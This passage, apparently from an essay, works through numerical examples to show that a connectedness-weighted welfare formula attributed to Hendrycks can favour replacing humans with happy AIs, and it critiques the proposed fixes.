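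The same averages favour replacement if the AIs are happy and know us well. Suppose a billion AIs carry 90 per cent of the human pattern and have a well-being of 100 each. Alone, they score 90. If a billion humans with a well-being of 50 each live alongside them, the shared pieces average 75 and the rest 50, so the score is only 72.5. Hendrycks wants AIs to build up long shared histories with people, so that the AIs have reason to protect them. But the more of our pattern the AIs carry, the less is lost under the formula when we disappear.

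An average also rises when someone unhappy dies, unless that person carried enough pieces that nobody else carries. Hendrycks presents the formula as a starting point and says there may be better measures of connectedness. One fix would be to give every carrier full credit for shared pieces instead of dividing it. But then the hundred trillion barely contented AIs would score 30 trillion, while the billion flourishing humans would score 50 billion, which is the result he set out to avoid.
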